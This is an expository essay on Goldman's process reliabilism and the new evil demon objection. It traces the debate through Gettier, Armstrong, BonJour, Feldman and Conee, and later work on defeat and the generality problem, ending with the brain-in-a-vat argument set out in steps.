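# Goldman's reliabilism, the brain in a vat, and the appeal to normal conditions

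## Justified belief, knowledge and deception: the background

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and justified belief. A justified belief is one that is epistemically proper to hold, even if it falls short of knowledge. In 1979 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused or sustains it, such as seeing or guessing. This view is called process reliabilism. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen objected in 1983, and Cohen alone in 1984, that a thinker deceived about everything by some power seems as justified as we are, although the thinker's ways of forming beliefs yield almost nothing true. A brain in a vat, fed artificial experiences, is a version of the same case. Reliabilists have been responding to this objection, called the new evil demon problem, ever since. On one family of replies, justification depends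 on how well a process works in normal conditions, wherever the believer happens to be. Jarrett Leplin's 2007 theory is a leading example.

### Milk in the fridge

Suppose Maria put a full carton of milk in the fridge last night and believes this morning that there is milk in the fridge. Whether her belief is true depends on what is in the fridge. If her flatmate finished the carton at midnight, her belief is false but still justified, because she remembers putting the milk there and has no reason to think that anyone touched it. Her brother has never looked in this fridge and believes there is milk in it because he badly wants cereal. If the milk is still there, his belief is true but unjustified.

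On the bad morning, Maria doesn't know that there is milk, because nobody can know a falsehood. Her brother doesn't know it either, because he is right by luck. He is like the person in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) who believes for no good reason that the number of stars is even and happens to be correct. Such cases persuaded many philosophers that knowledge requires justification as well as truth and belief.

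Reliabilists can count Maria's false belief as justified because a reliable process only has to tend to yield true beliefs rather than false ones. This is usually understood as a high ratio of true to false beliefs over some range of situations. Goldman left the required ratio vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) allows a threshold below 1.0 but requires one above .50, presumably well above. Memory can therefore be reliable even though it gave Maria a false belief this morning. The range of situations is called the domain of evaluation, and most of the theories that answer the new evil demon problem differ in how they define it.

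### How causes came into it

Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that this is wrong with two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The inference is valid, so if Smith is justified in believing the premise, he is justified in believing the conclusion. But Jones doesn't own a Ford, since the car he is driving is rented, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

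Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, proposed that Smith lacks knowledge because the fact that makes his belief true, Brown's being in Barcelona, played no part in causing him to believe it. On Goldman's early theory, a person knows an empirical fact if and only if that fact is connected in an "appropriate" causal way with the person's believing it. Someone who finds old lava around a mountain and infers that it once erupted knows this if the lava came from the eruption. Suppose instead that somebody cleared all the lava away, and a century later a second man, unaware of the real volcano, scattered fresh lava as a hoax. The observer then has the same evidence and the same true belief, but does not know that the mountain erupted. Goldman was aware of how much this departed from the tradition, which evaluated beliefs by logic and justification and left their causes to others.

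The idea that a belief's source matters is older than Goldman's theory. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote a short note, *Knowledge*, in 1929, which was published posthumously in 1931. According to its abstract, a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and "obtained by a reliable process". Ramsey's 1926 essay is even closer to Goldman's theory because it is about reasonable belief, which need not be knowledge. According to *Ramsey's Reliabilism* (Tang, 2025), Ramsey judged single opinions by the mental habits behind them. If someone habitually passes from "this toadstool is yellow" to "this toadstool is unwholesome", Ramsey wrote, the best degree of confidence for that person is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

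Tang notices that if most yellow toadstools are unwholesome but we only ever see the wholesome ones, the habit of judging them unwholesome is mostly right across all yellow toadstools but wrong about the ones we see. Assessing the habit therefore requires deciding which toadstools should count. That question about the domain of evaluation was already present in the toadstool example, decades before anyone used a brain in a vat to raise it.

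David Armstrong, in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), turned the causal idea into one about reliability. In a passage reprinted on the web page *David M. Armstrong* (2012), a man is so deranged and hypersensitive that almost any strong stimulus makes him believe he hears a certain sort of sound. One day the stimulus is a sound of that sort. The fact causes the belief, as a causal theory requires, but the man doesn't know, since almost any other strong stimulus would have made him believe the same thing. Armstrong concluded that the causal theory needs a reliability condition, and that this condition makes the causal part unnecessary. He compared a belief that amounts to knowledge to the reading on a good thermometer, which is tied to the temperature by the laws of nature.

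Ramsey's note and Armstrong's book are about knowledge. Armstrong thought reliability could take the place of justification, at least in its traditional sense of having an argument to offer. In 1979, Goldman said instead that a belief's justification consists in its being reliably produced.

### Two walkers and two pools

Armstrong also introduced the word "externalist" in print, crediting it to Gregory O'Hair. He used it for theories on which knowledge rests on a natural relation between a belief and the situation that makes it true. Philosophers soon applied the word to justification as well, where the main division in this dispute is between internalists and externalists. Internalists hold that a belief's justification depends only on the believer's own mental states, or on what the believer can reach by reflection. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, call the first version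 mentalism and the second accessibilism. They prefer mentalism and infer from it that any two possible individuals who are exactly alike mentally are justified in exactly the same beliefs, to the same extent, a claim that externalists deny.

Internalists and some externalists disagree about two walkers who each see what looks like a pool of water ahead and believe that it is one. Their experiences, memories and everything else in their minds match. The first walks in ordinary country, where things that look like pools generally are pools, while the second is unknowingly in a country full of mirages. Both pools are real, so the two beliefs are equally true. An internalist says that the walkers are equally justified, because nothing in their minds differs. An externalist who measures reliability in the believer's own surroundings says that only the first is justified.

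Everyone can agree about what the walkers know. The second walker is right by luck, and an internalist about justification can say that this walker, like Smith, has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge.

Feldman and Conee argue for internalism by comparing pairs of believers. Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned lobby and read a forecast of great heat. Bob then steps outside and feels the heat, which makes his belief that the day is hot better justified than Ray's. An expert and a novice get the same look at a woodpecker, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is one. In each pair, a difference between the two minds explains the difference in justification, and Feldman and Conee generalise that nothing outside the mind is ever needed to explain such a difference. They say that this supports internalism but does not prove it. The examples give less support than their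 number suggests, because none of them keeps the mind the same while varying reliability, as the example of the walkers does.

Externalists have their own cases. In one from Goldman's 1967 essay, a person read long ago in an encyclopedia that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809, and has since forgotten the encyclopedia and all other evidence for the date. Goldman thought it clear that the person still knows the date, because memory has preserved a belief with a good origin, and that we would know drastically less if forgetting a belief's origin meant losing the knowledge. An internalist could answer that a remembered belief is supported by how the memory seems now. Feldman and Conee describe Hilary, whose abductors have recently put his brain in a vat and given him a false memory of eating oatmeal. They count his belief as well justified if the memory is vivid and ordinary, but not if it is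 faint and strikes him as odd.

### Why the cases are imaginary

The walkers are invented, as are most of the people whose beliefs philosophers discuss in this debate. To discuss such people precisely, philosophers use the notion of a possible world, which is a complete way things could have been. The actual world is one of these. In a second, everything is much as it is here, except that the cat now on the mat is on her perch. In a third, there are no cats or mats, only a brain in a vat with cat-like images running through it. The second world is nearer to ours than the third because less has changed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* grants, philosophers disagree about which worlds are possible and how to tell the near ones from the far, but examples like the cat are clear enough to work with.

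Goldman was already appealing to nearby possibilities in 1976. In his example, Henry is driving through the country, points at a barn and says that it is a barn. He is right, and the barn causes his belief. Unknown to him, every other "barn" in the district is a painted front. Most people who hear the story say that Henry doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have called a painted front a barn if he had pointed a little further down the road.

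A theory of justification is meant to hold in all possible worlds, because it aims to say what being justified is, not just what usually accompanies it. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, states the simplest reliabilist theory in this form: in every possible world, a belief has justification, at least until something defeats it, if and only if the process that caused or sustained it reliably produces true beliefs in that world. One clear counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is far-fetched, just as Gettier's argument works whether or not Smith ever existed.

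A second reason to consider strange cases is that reliability and good evidence usually occur together in everyday life. Careful looking is reliable and provides evidence, whereas wishful thinking is unreliable and provides none. As Beddor observes, ordinary examples of good and bad beliefs therefore fit both reliabilism and its rivals. To find out which property justifies a belief, we need a case that has one property without the other, and such cases are rare in the actual world.

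The method's weak point is its reliance on verdicts about counterexamples. A counterexample refutes a theory only if the verdict on it is right, and a theorist can always keep the theory and reject the verdict.

### Necessary and sufficient

The words "if and only if" in the simple theory join two claims, and different cases count against each. A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, as truth is for knowledge. A condition is sufficient if its presence is enough for the thing to occur. The case of Maria's brother shows that truth isn't sufficient for knowledge, and Gettier's cases show that truth, belief and justification together aren't sufficient either.

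Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not sufficient for justification, using the example of a clairvoyant called Norman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* quotes the example. Norman's power is completely reliable under the conditions that usually hold, but he has no evidence for or against his having it, and none about where the President is. One day the power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour judges this belief unjustified, though a reliable process produced it. Some externalists disagree. Amia Srinivasan compares Norman with Nour, a woman who leaves a pleasant dinner convinced that her host is racist, without being able to say why. Nour has picked up subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows her host is racist, and so that her belief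 is justified, although she can defend it no better than Norman can defend his.

Imagine a brain kept alive in a vat and fed experiences exactly like those of an ordinary person. Its beliefs seem justified, but the processes that produce them are unreliable. The case therefore bears on reliabilism's claim that reliability is necessary for justification.

The two objections call for different changes to reliabilism. A reliabilist who accepts BonJour's verdict on Norman can add a condition. Jack Lyons, for instance, also requires that a belief not based on inference come from a cognitive system that developed through both learning and innate constraints. Norman's power, as most readers picture it, did not develop that way. Adding a condition cannot make the vat subject's beliefs justified, because they already fail the reliability condition. To count them as justified, a reliabilist has to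 redefine reliability or change the domain of evaluation over which it is measured.

### Descartes' demon and the later one

In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes imagined a powerful demon bent on deceiving him and asked what he could still be certain of. The brain in a vat is a modern version of this scenario, with a computer wired to a brain in place of the demon. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out the sceptic's reasoning in three steps. If I know that snow is white, then I know that I am not a brain in a vat. I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat. So I do not know that snow is white, and the same goes for any other belief about the world outside me. The argument is made in the first person, by a thinker who does not know which situation is real.

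A sceptic can raise the same worry about justification, and reliabilists can reply with an example from Beddor, the belief that one is sitting in a chair, which comes from sight and touch. If the world is roughly as common sense supposes, sight and touch are reliable, so the belief is justified, and merely being able to imagine a demon doesn't change that. One might object that we can't tell whether our senses are reliable. Beddor answers first that the sceptic claimed justified beliefs about the world are impossible whatever the world is like, so showing one way they could be possible refutes the claim. Second, the belief that one's senses are reliable also comes from some process, and if that process is reliable, this belief is justified too. Beddor admits that none of this would persuade a committed sceptic.

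Internalists who rest justification on experience find it harder to answer the sceptic. Let E be the fact that I seem to be sitting in a chair, C the hypothesis that I am, and D the hypothesis that a demon is giving me the illusion. By Bayes' theorem, learning E multiplies the probability of C by Pr(E|C)/Pr(E) and that of D by Pr(E|D)/Pr(E). Both hypotheses make E almost certain, so both factors are close to 1/Pr(E). The experience therefore raises the probability of both hypotheses but leaves their ratio almost unchanged, so if C is the better hypothesis, it must be for some reason other than the experience.

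Lehrer and Cohen set the sceptic aside and asked whether a deceived person's beliefs can be justified. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, you are not deceived and you know a good deal about the world. In another possible world, a demon deceives a counterpart of yours throughout, but the counterpart has had the same experiences as you since birth, shares your apparent memories, and reasons as you do. The story stipulates which of the two you are, so how you could tell is not at issue. The question is whether your counterpart is justified in believing that there is a chair in the room, though nobody suggests that your counterpart knows it.

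The reliabilist replies to the sceptic that ordinary beliefs are justified if the senses are in fact reliable. This defends our beliefs against Descartes' demon argument, but the same simple theory implies that a careful thinker's beliefs are unjustified if her senses are unreliable, even when nothing in her experience reveals it.

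## A mountain goat and a disputed memory: Goldman's 1979 theory

The simple theory behind that verdict is a shortened version of one Goldman put forward in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). His full theory adds separate rules for beliefs that come from other beliefs, and a condition for people who ignore good evidence against what they believe. Goldman wanted to describe the standards people already use to call beliefs justified, not to improve them. Where those standards are vague, he was content to leave his theory vague too.

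One of Goldman's two demands on any theory of justified belief was that it state the conditions for justification without epistemic terms such as "justified", "knows", "sees that" or "has good grounds". He allowed terms such as "believes", "is true" and "causes". His model was act-utilitarianism, on which an action is right if and only if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative. This condition contains no ethical words. By contrast, someone who says that a belief is justified when the believer has good grounds for it may be correct, but we still need to know what makes grounds good.

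The other demand was that the conditions explain why a belief is justified. Suppose the rule is that your belief that you are having a sensation of red is justified whenever you are having one. This rule may have no exceptions. But being in a state and believing that you are in it isn't always enough for justification, and the rule doesn't explain why it is enough for sensations.

Goldman assumed only that something makes a justified belief justified. The believer need not know what it is or be able to put it into words. Many philosophers had instead thought of a justification as an argument the believer could give if challenged.

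### The surgeon and the logic teacher

Goldman first looked for counterexamples to some older rules, including the rule that a belief is justified if the believer is psychologically incapable of doubting it. During the Watergate affair, someone might have revered the presidency so much that no evidence could make him doubt Nixon's honesty, but that inability wouldn't have justified his trust in Nixon.

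Goldman rejected a more promising rule, that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. He imagined a law of nature by which people believe "I am in brain-state B" when, and only when, they are in that state, where B is a highly specific arrangement of neural activity. A surgeon operating on a patient's brain puts it into state B, and the patient suddenly believes that he is in brain-state B. The law guarantees that his belief is true, but we would hardly call it justified.

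A belief can be unjustified even if logic, rather than a law of nature, guarantees its truth. Humperdink is learning logic from Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches him that any statement of the form "A or B or C ..." with at least 40 different parts is very probably true. Humperdink then comes across a 40-part statement whose seventh part is "I exist". Such a statement is true if even one of its parts is true, and anyone who believes it must exist, so nobody can believe it falsely. Humperdink doesn't notice this and believes the statement because it has 40 parts, so his belief is clearly unjustified. Goldman can't solve the problem by requiring the believer to recognise the guarantee, because "recognise" is an epistemic term and he had ruled out such terms.

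Goldman thought these rules fail because they put no condition on what causes the belief. He could therefore construct counterexamples to such rules by imagining someone who satisfies the rule but whose belief has a bad cause. The same method works on rules about inference. Suppose a woman justifiably believes that every shop in town is shut, which entails that the bakery is shut. She believes the bakery is shut, but only because she read a warning against bread in her horoscope. Her belief follows from something she justifiably believes, but she never made the inference, and the belief is unjustified.

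Keith Lehrer, who later helped formulate the new evil demon problem, had already argued against requiring a particular cause. In his 1974 example, a lawyer has good evidence that his client is innocent, but only his faith in fortune-telling cards convinces him of it. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know it. Goldman was unconvinced. The more clearly he imagined the belief resting on the cards alone, the more wrong it seemed to call the belief knowledge, or even justified. His requirement is also milder than it may sound, because he counted whatever sustains a belief as one of its causes. If the lawyer began by trusting the cards but now believes because of the evidence, his belief can be justified.

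### A goat at thirty yards

To find out which causes justify beliefs, Goldman compared processes that we distrust with processes that we trust. Confused reasoning, wishful thinking, emotional attachment, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, a large proportion of which are false, while ordinary perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce justified beliefs, most of which are true. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it.

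Justification comes in degrees, and Goldman argued that it rises and falls with reliability. Suppose Jones believes that he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is better justified if he had a good look at it from 30 yards away than if he glimpsed it from a great distance, and brief or distant looks lead to more mistakes. Likewise, hazy memories are wrong more often than distinct ones, and generalisations from biased samples more often than those from random or varied samples. Evidentialists, who hold that a belief's justification depends on how well the believer's evidence supports it, can answer that a close look also provides more evidence, so the match between justification and reliability doesn't favour reliabilism over their view.

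Goldman used "process" to mean a repeatable operation that turns certain inputs into beliefs. Memory, for example, can take in a belief that Lincoln was born in 1809 and yield the same belief years later. The operation has to be repeatable because one that happens only once can't produce true beliefs 80% of the time. With some hesitation, Goldman also confined processes to events inside the believer's nervous system, since he thought that justification depends on how well believers handle the stimulation they receive. The goat's distance therefore matters only through its effect on Jones's eyes, so a brain in a vat whose nervous activity matches Jones's is using the same process, even if there is no goat.

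### Sixty true beliefs in a hundred

In Goldman's first formulation, principle (5), a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. He then noticed that reliability, as he had defined it, is too strict a requirement for reasoning and memory. Suppose someone applies a certain kind of inference to 100 beliefs, 60 of which are true. The 60 true beliefs lead to 58 true conclusions and 2 false ones, and the 40 false beliefs all lead to false conclusions. The inference is only 58% reliable overall, but 40 of its 42 false conclusions come from false inputs. Given true inputs, it is right 58 times out of 60, or about 97% of the time. Goldman called a process conditionally reliable if a sufficient proportion of its outputs are true when its inputs are true.

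Goldman replaced (5) with two principles. Principle (6A) covers processes that don't start from beliefs, such as perception. If such a process is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified. Principle (6B) covers processes that do start from beliefs, such as inference. If such a process is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it starts from are justified, the belief it produces is justified. Only beliefs that meet the conditions of (6A) or (6B) are justified. Although the conditions in (6B) include the word "justified", the theory isn't circular, because every chain of inferences starts from beliefs covered by (6A), whose conditions contain no epistemic terms.

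If Jones sees the goat clearly, his belief that it is a goat is justified by (6A). If he then infers that there must be grass nearby, (6B) extends the justification to that belief. If he had only guessed that the animal was a goat, the same inference would have given him an unjustified belief. Goldman admitted that we are tempted to call people justified when they reason well from bad premises, since they did as well as could be expected given what they already believed. He called the view that judges only this last step of reasoning "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism". He preferred to judge a belief's whole history because he wanted justification to stay close to knowledge, and a sound last step isn't enough for knowledge.

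Small risks of error add up over a long chain of inferences. Suppose that each of Jones's inferences is right 58 times out of 60 when its input is true, and that a false input always leads to a false conclusion. If he starts from a truth, the chance that his conclusion is true after n inferences is (58/60)^n. This falls below one half at the 21st inference, yet (6B) counts every conclusion in the chain as justified. Goldman replied in a note that our ordinary notion of justification took shape before anyone recognised this kind of problem, so a theory of that notion isn't wrong to share the problem. Anyone who wants more than a theory of the ordinary notion could strengthen the principles. His reply works only if ordinary people would go on calling such conclusions justified, and many would probably stop well before the 21st.

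### Where the belief came from

Goldman called his theory "Historical Reliabilism" because (6A) and (6B) make a belief's justification depend on how the belief came about. He contrasted it with "Current Time-Slice" theories, borrowing the phrase from Robert Nozick. On a time-slice theory, a belief's justification depends entirely on what is true of the believer at the time. Some of these theories base all justification on the believer's present experiences, and others on how well the believer's present beliefs fit together.

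Suppose Ann is the person who learned Lincoln's birth date from an encyclopedia and then forgot the source. Ben has the same belief because he once took a wild guess, which he has also forgotten, and their minds are now exactly alike. A time-slice theorist has to say that they are equally justified, and so do Feldman and Conee, who hold that people who are mentally alike are justified in the same beliefs. On Goldman's theory, only Ann's belief is justified, because memory can preserve a belief's justification but can't create any.

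Ann couldn't defend her belief if asked, and for all she can tell, she might be in Ben's position. Goldman accepted this. He thought people can have justified beliefs without knowing that they are justified, just as they can know something without knowing that they know it. We lack special access to many facts about ourselves, and he saw no reason why the justification of our beliefs should be an exception.

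Some beliefs seem to be justified without a history. For example, the pain someone feels now seems enough to justify his belief that he is in pain. Goldman answered that introspection is a quick form of looking back, so this belief does have a history, though a brief one. He took a similar view of simple logical truths. Grasping one feels instantaneous, but it takes mental operations that we can't observe in ourselves.

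### Jones and his parents

Goldman then showed that a reliable history isn't enough for justification. Jones remembers being seven years old. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of the period. They made this up. Despite their testimony, Jones still believes what he remembers. His memories are genuine and come from reliable processes, so by (6A) and (6B) his beliefs are justified. Goldman judged that they are not, because Jones ignores strong evidence against them. Such evidence is usually called a defeater.

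Requiring Jones also to be justified in believing that his memories have a reliable source would use "justified" to explain justification. If he only has to believe it, he meets the requirement, because he stubbornly trusts his memory. If a reliable process has to produce this further belief, small children and animals have no justified beliefs, because they have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from. Goldman thought that they surely can have justified beliefs.

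Goldman's better answer was that Jones could have taken proper account of what his parents told him, and would then have stopped believing those memories. Under principle (10), a belief that results from a reliable process is justified if the believer had no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief, had he used it as well. Jones would have lost some true beliefs by using such a process, but he couldn't have known that.

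The condition would be far too strict if every possible inquiry counted as available, because further research might overturn almost any justified belief. Goldman meant only processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies. He conceded that this is vague, and he recognised that (10) changes the theory fundamentally, since a belief's justification now depends partly on processes that the believer should have used and didn't.

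### A sceptic's advice

Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, argues that (10) gives the wrong verdict on Harry, who sees a tree in front of him and believes that it is there. Harry is very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a thoroughgoing sceptic in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe then. He admires the Unger of 1975 so much that he would suspend judgement about the tree if he thought about Unger's advice. But he isn't thinking about Unger and hasn't had a sceptical thought in years. His method of predicting Unger's advice is reliable and available to him, and using it would have made him give up his belief. By (10), his belief is therefore defeated, although he has no good reason to give it up.

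A defender of (10) might count only processes that yield opinions on the subject of the belief, which here is trees and not Unger. Beddor responds by imagining a philosopher who is right about mathematics, physics and history but is a sceptic about trees alone. Someone who could reliably predict and adopt all her opinions would have a process that yields many true beliefs and leads them to suspend judgement about trees. The mere availability of that process doesn't seem to defeat anyone's belief that there is a tree either.

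In Beddor's other example, a reliable friend tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, then tells him that budget cuts have ended the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that he wouldn't believe anything Victor says, however long he reflected. Victor's testimony seems to defeat Clarence's belief, but Clarence has no available process that would have made him give it up. This example has since lost some of its force. As Beddor suggests in *Reasons for Reliabilism*, a defender of (10) could ask what a process is disposed to do instead of what would have happened if the believer had used it. The defender could then say that Clarence's general process of believing what people tell him is disposed to make him drop the belief.

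In the later essay, Beddor gives more weight to cases in which one defeater defeats another, a problem he credits to Jack Lyons. Suppose a trustworthy aunt tells Jones that his parents invented the story about his amnesia. Jones should now be free to trust his memories again. But his parents are still generally reliable, so believing them is still a reliable process available to him, and if he used it, he would give up the beliefs based on his memories. According to (10), those beliefs therefore remain defeated, whatever his aunt tells him.

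Beddor also revives an objection that Richard Fumerton made in 1988. Principle (10) lets conditionally reliable processes such as inference defeat a belief, and an inference needs premises. A woman might see a red wall and believe, for no good reason, that red lights are shining on it. If unjustified premises are enough for defeat, she loses her justification for believing that the wall is red, although she ought to give up her belief about the lights instead. If only justified premises can defeat a belief, Goldman's account of justification depends on a notion of defeat that itself depends on justification, which his first demand on a theory of justification rules out.

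Lyons defended Goldman's account of defeat in 2009. In *The Structure of Defeat*, he and Graham remain reliabilists but accept that the account is flawed. Goldman asked what a person would have believed after using another process. Graham and Lyons think he should have asked what the person's available processes give them justification to believe, whether or not the person would believe it. Clarence's ability to learn from testimony gives him justification to believe Victor, even though his hatred stops him from doing so. Harry's predictions of Unger's advice give him justification for beliefs about Unger, but not for believing that there is no tree or that his eyes are deceiving him.

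On Graham and Lyons's account, defeat comes in degrees because some processes are more available than others. Chuck believes that he has never owned a weapon, but his parents gave him some Chinese throwing stars for a birthday in the 1980s. His justification is much weaker if he would remember the gift after three seconds' thought, but only slightly weaker if he would remember it only after long concentration and some ninja films. Graham and Lyons call their account a sketch and leave a full treatment of defeated defeaters for later.

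*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) makes a more basic complaint. Under (10), a justified belief has to come from a process as reliable as the believer could manage, whereas the original idea required only that the process be reliable enough. The essay tries to explain defeat without any such addition. Una and Bianca are on Mars with a reliable thermometer, and each takes a reading and believes it. Bianca then takes a second reading, which disagrees with the first, and ignores it. Compared only with other beliefs based on one reading of a good thermometer, Bianca's belief looks as reliable as Una's. But only about half of the beliefs are true among people whose whole state of mind is like Bianca's, including the conflicting reading.

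This explains why Bianca's belief is unjustified, but it also counts some beliefs as justified that shouldn't be. If evidence that Bianca ignores can count against her belief, then ignored evidence should also be able to count in a belief's favour. Someone who believes something out of wishful thinking, and then receives and ignores excellent evidence for it, would become justified. The essay treats this as the harder problem and concludes that reliabilists need two measures of reliability to solve it.

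### Smith's maple tree

All these principles refer to "the process" that produced a belief, but Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that any such process can be described in endlessly many ways. In their example, a woman called Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree nearby and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is clearly justified. The process in her eyes and brain can be described as forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. It can also be described as judging that a maple is near from an experience of maple-shaped leaves, which is much more reliable. And because she was looking through a window, it can be described as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly. The generality problem is that process reliabilism doesn't tell us whether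 Smith's belief is justified until we know which of these descriptions counts.

Goldman had seen the difficulty in 1979. If we count only actual cases, a process described so narrowly that it occurs only once is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. He thought we ordinarily describe processes broadly, but he couldn't give an exact rule. He suggested that the relevant processes must work on inputs with any content. Otherwise, if the Pope is infallible, "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would be a perfectly reliable process, and Goldman didn't want to count the resulting beliefs as justified for that reason.

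Conee and Feldman reply that everyday descriptions are too numerous and too broad. One of Goldman's own descriptions, from his mountain goat example, is brief and hasty scanning. A quick glance can give you an extremely well justified belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a justified belief about exactly how many leaves it has. If both beliefs come from the same process, they should be equally justified.

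Conee and Feldman also set conditions for any solution. Reliabilists can't simply pick whichever description gives the right answer in each case. That would be like explaining horse races by saying that the suitable type of horse wins, then using the results to decide which type is suitable. Reliabilists also can't sort all beliefs into those based on adequate evidence and those based on inadequate evidence, because that would be evidentialism under another name. Conee and Feldman judged the prospects for a solution to be "worse than bleak".

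Some reliabilists have since returned to everyday descriptions with experimental evidence. Beddor describes a study in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants used the same verb. In a second experiment, some participants rated how reliable the character's process was and others rated how justified the belief was, and the two sets of ratings correlated strongly. These results suggest that people share ways of describing processes. They don't resolve the point about the leaves, though, because "she saw it at a glance" describes both beliefs equally well.

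Lyons looks to cognitive science instead. He identifies a process with the procedure the mind uses to handle the information, together with the psychological variables that systematically affect its performance, such as the lighting, the size of the image on the retina and how the person distributes their attention. Recognising a tree and estimating its number of leaves presumably involve different procedures, so Lyons can treat the two beliefs differently. But stating the relevant process exactly takes a good deal of psychology that ordinary people don't know.

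Goldman later argued that we don't need to state it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. He can't specify how she grips the ball or chooses her angle, but he can tell that she has some reliable way of shooting. This shows that we can know a process is reliable without being able to describe it in detail. Whether the example helps with Smith is less clear, because Conee and Feldman ask what makes one description the right one, not how we find out which one is right.

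Bishop argues that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not just reliabilism. People are sometimes justified in a belief because they know that they reached it by a reliable kind of reasoning, and any theory that allows this needs a way to determine which description of the reasoning matters. If Bishop is right, the problem gives us no reason to prefer evidentialism, but reliabilists still need an answer.

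### Frequency and propensity

Even if we agree that Smith's process is recognising nearby trees by sight in daylight, we still have to decide which uses of it to count. Goldman noticed that a "tendency" to produce true beliefs could mean either how often the process actually yields true beliefs in the long run or a propensity, which also covers what would happen in situations that never arise. If someone tosses a fair coin three times and then melts it down, it may have landed heads every time, but its propensity to land heads was still one half. Similarly, a method that people used only on a few lucky occasions would have a perfect record even though its propensity to produce true beliefs was poor.

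Goldman left this open, as he did the exact degree of reliability that justification requires, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification is vague on both points. We usually assume that a process will go on working about as well as it has so far, and that it would work about as well in other circumstances much like those of the actual world. As long as that is so, it makes no difference which meaning we choose.

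The choice of time period can matter too. In an objection reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Frise points out that believing the weather forecast is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. A reliabilist has to say whether the justification for today's belief about rain depends on the forecasters' record today, over the past few years or over all time.

Conee and Feldman treat the choice of situations as separate from the generality problem, and for the sake of argument they borrow an answer from William Alston. On Alston's definition, a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produced would be true across many different situations of the kinds we ordinarily meet. Goldman had briefly considered a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, and wasn't sure whether wishful thinking would justify beliefs there. On Alston's definition it wouldn't,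 provided "we" means us and not the inhabitants of that world. The definition would also make sight reliable even for someone a demon constantly deceives.

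## The deceived brain in a vat: the counterexample

The simple theory, unlike Alston's, counts only what happens in the believer's own world. Philosophers usually test it on two people with matching minds in different worlds, whom Graham calls Norma and Vicki. Norma is an ordinary adult with good eyesight who is walking around a park. Vicki has exactly the same experiences and thoughts, but in her world she is floating in a vat of nutrients while an enormous computer feeds her senses. When Norma sees a duck on the pond, the computer gives Vicki the same kind of experience, and Vicki believes that there is a duck in front of her. There is no duck or pond, but Vicki has no way of finding this out.

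### 950 and 0

Suppose that each woman forms 1,000 perceptual beliefs during the walk, and that 950 of Norma's are true and none of Vicki's are. Norma's truth ratio is then 0.95, and Vicki's is 0. If justification requires a ratio of 0.9, none of Vicki's beliefs are justified, but all of Norma's are, including the 50 false ones, because a reliable process produced them. A few true beliefs wouldn't help Vicki, since she would need more than 500 to pass even the lowest threshold that reliabilists consider.

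The figure for Vicki depends on whose beliefs we count. If 99 ordinary walkers shared her world and each scored as well as Norma, perception there would yield 99 × 950 = 94,050 true beliefs out of 100,000, or about 94%. Vicki's beliefs could then count as justified on the simple theory. Beddor avoids this problem in his version of the story, in which a demon deceives a woman called Renée and everyone else in her world. We should likewise assume that everyone in Vicki's world is in a vat.

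Vicki is right that she seems to see a duck and that seven and five make twelve. But on Goldman's theory, her beliefs about her surroundings are unjustified, along with whatever she infers from them. If she believes there is a duck nearby and infers that there is an animal nearby, her inference is conditionally reliable, but it starts from an unjustified belief, so by Goldman's principle (6B) the conclusion is unjustified too.

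Many philosophers find this verdict hard to accept. Vicki looks as carefully as Norma and has no more reason to distrust her eyes. On the internalist view that Graham describes, she is supposed to take her experience at face value.

### The argument in steps

The objection to reliabilism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Norma's perceptual beliefs are justified.
2. Vicki's perceptual beliefs are as well justified as Norma's.
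3. The process that produces Vicki's perceptual beliefs is unreliable in her world.
4. So a belief can be justified even though an unreliable process produced it.

Simple reliabilism implies that (4) is false. Since (3) is part of the story and only a sceptic would deny (1), the dispute is about (2). But (2) is stronger than the argument needs, because reliabilism already has a problem if even one of Vicki's perceptual beliefs is justified, even if a little less justified than Norma's.

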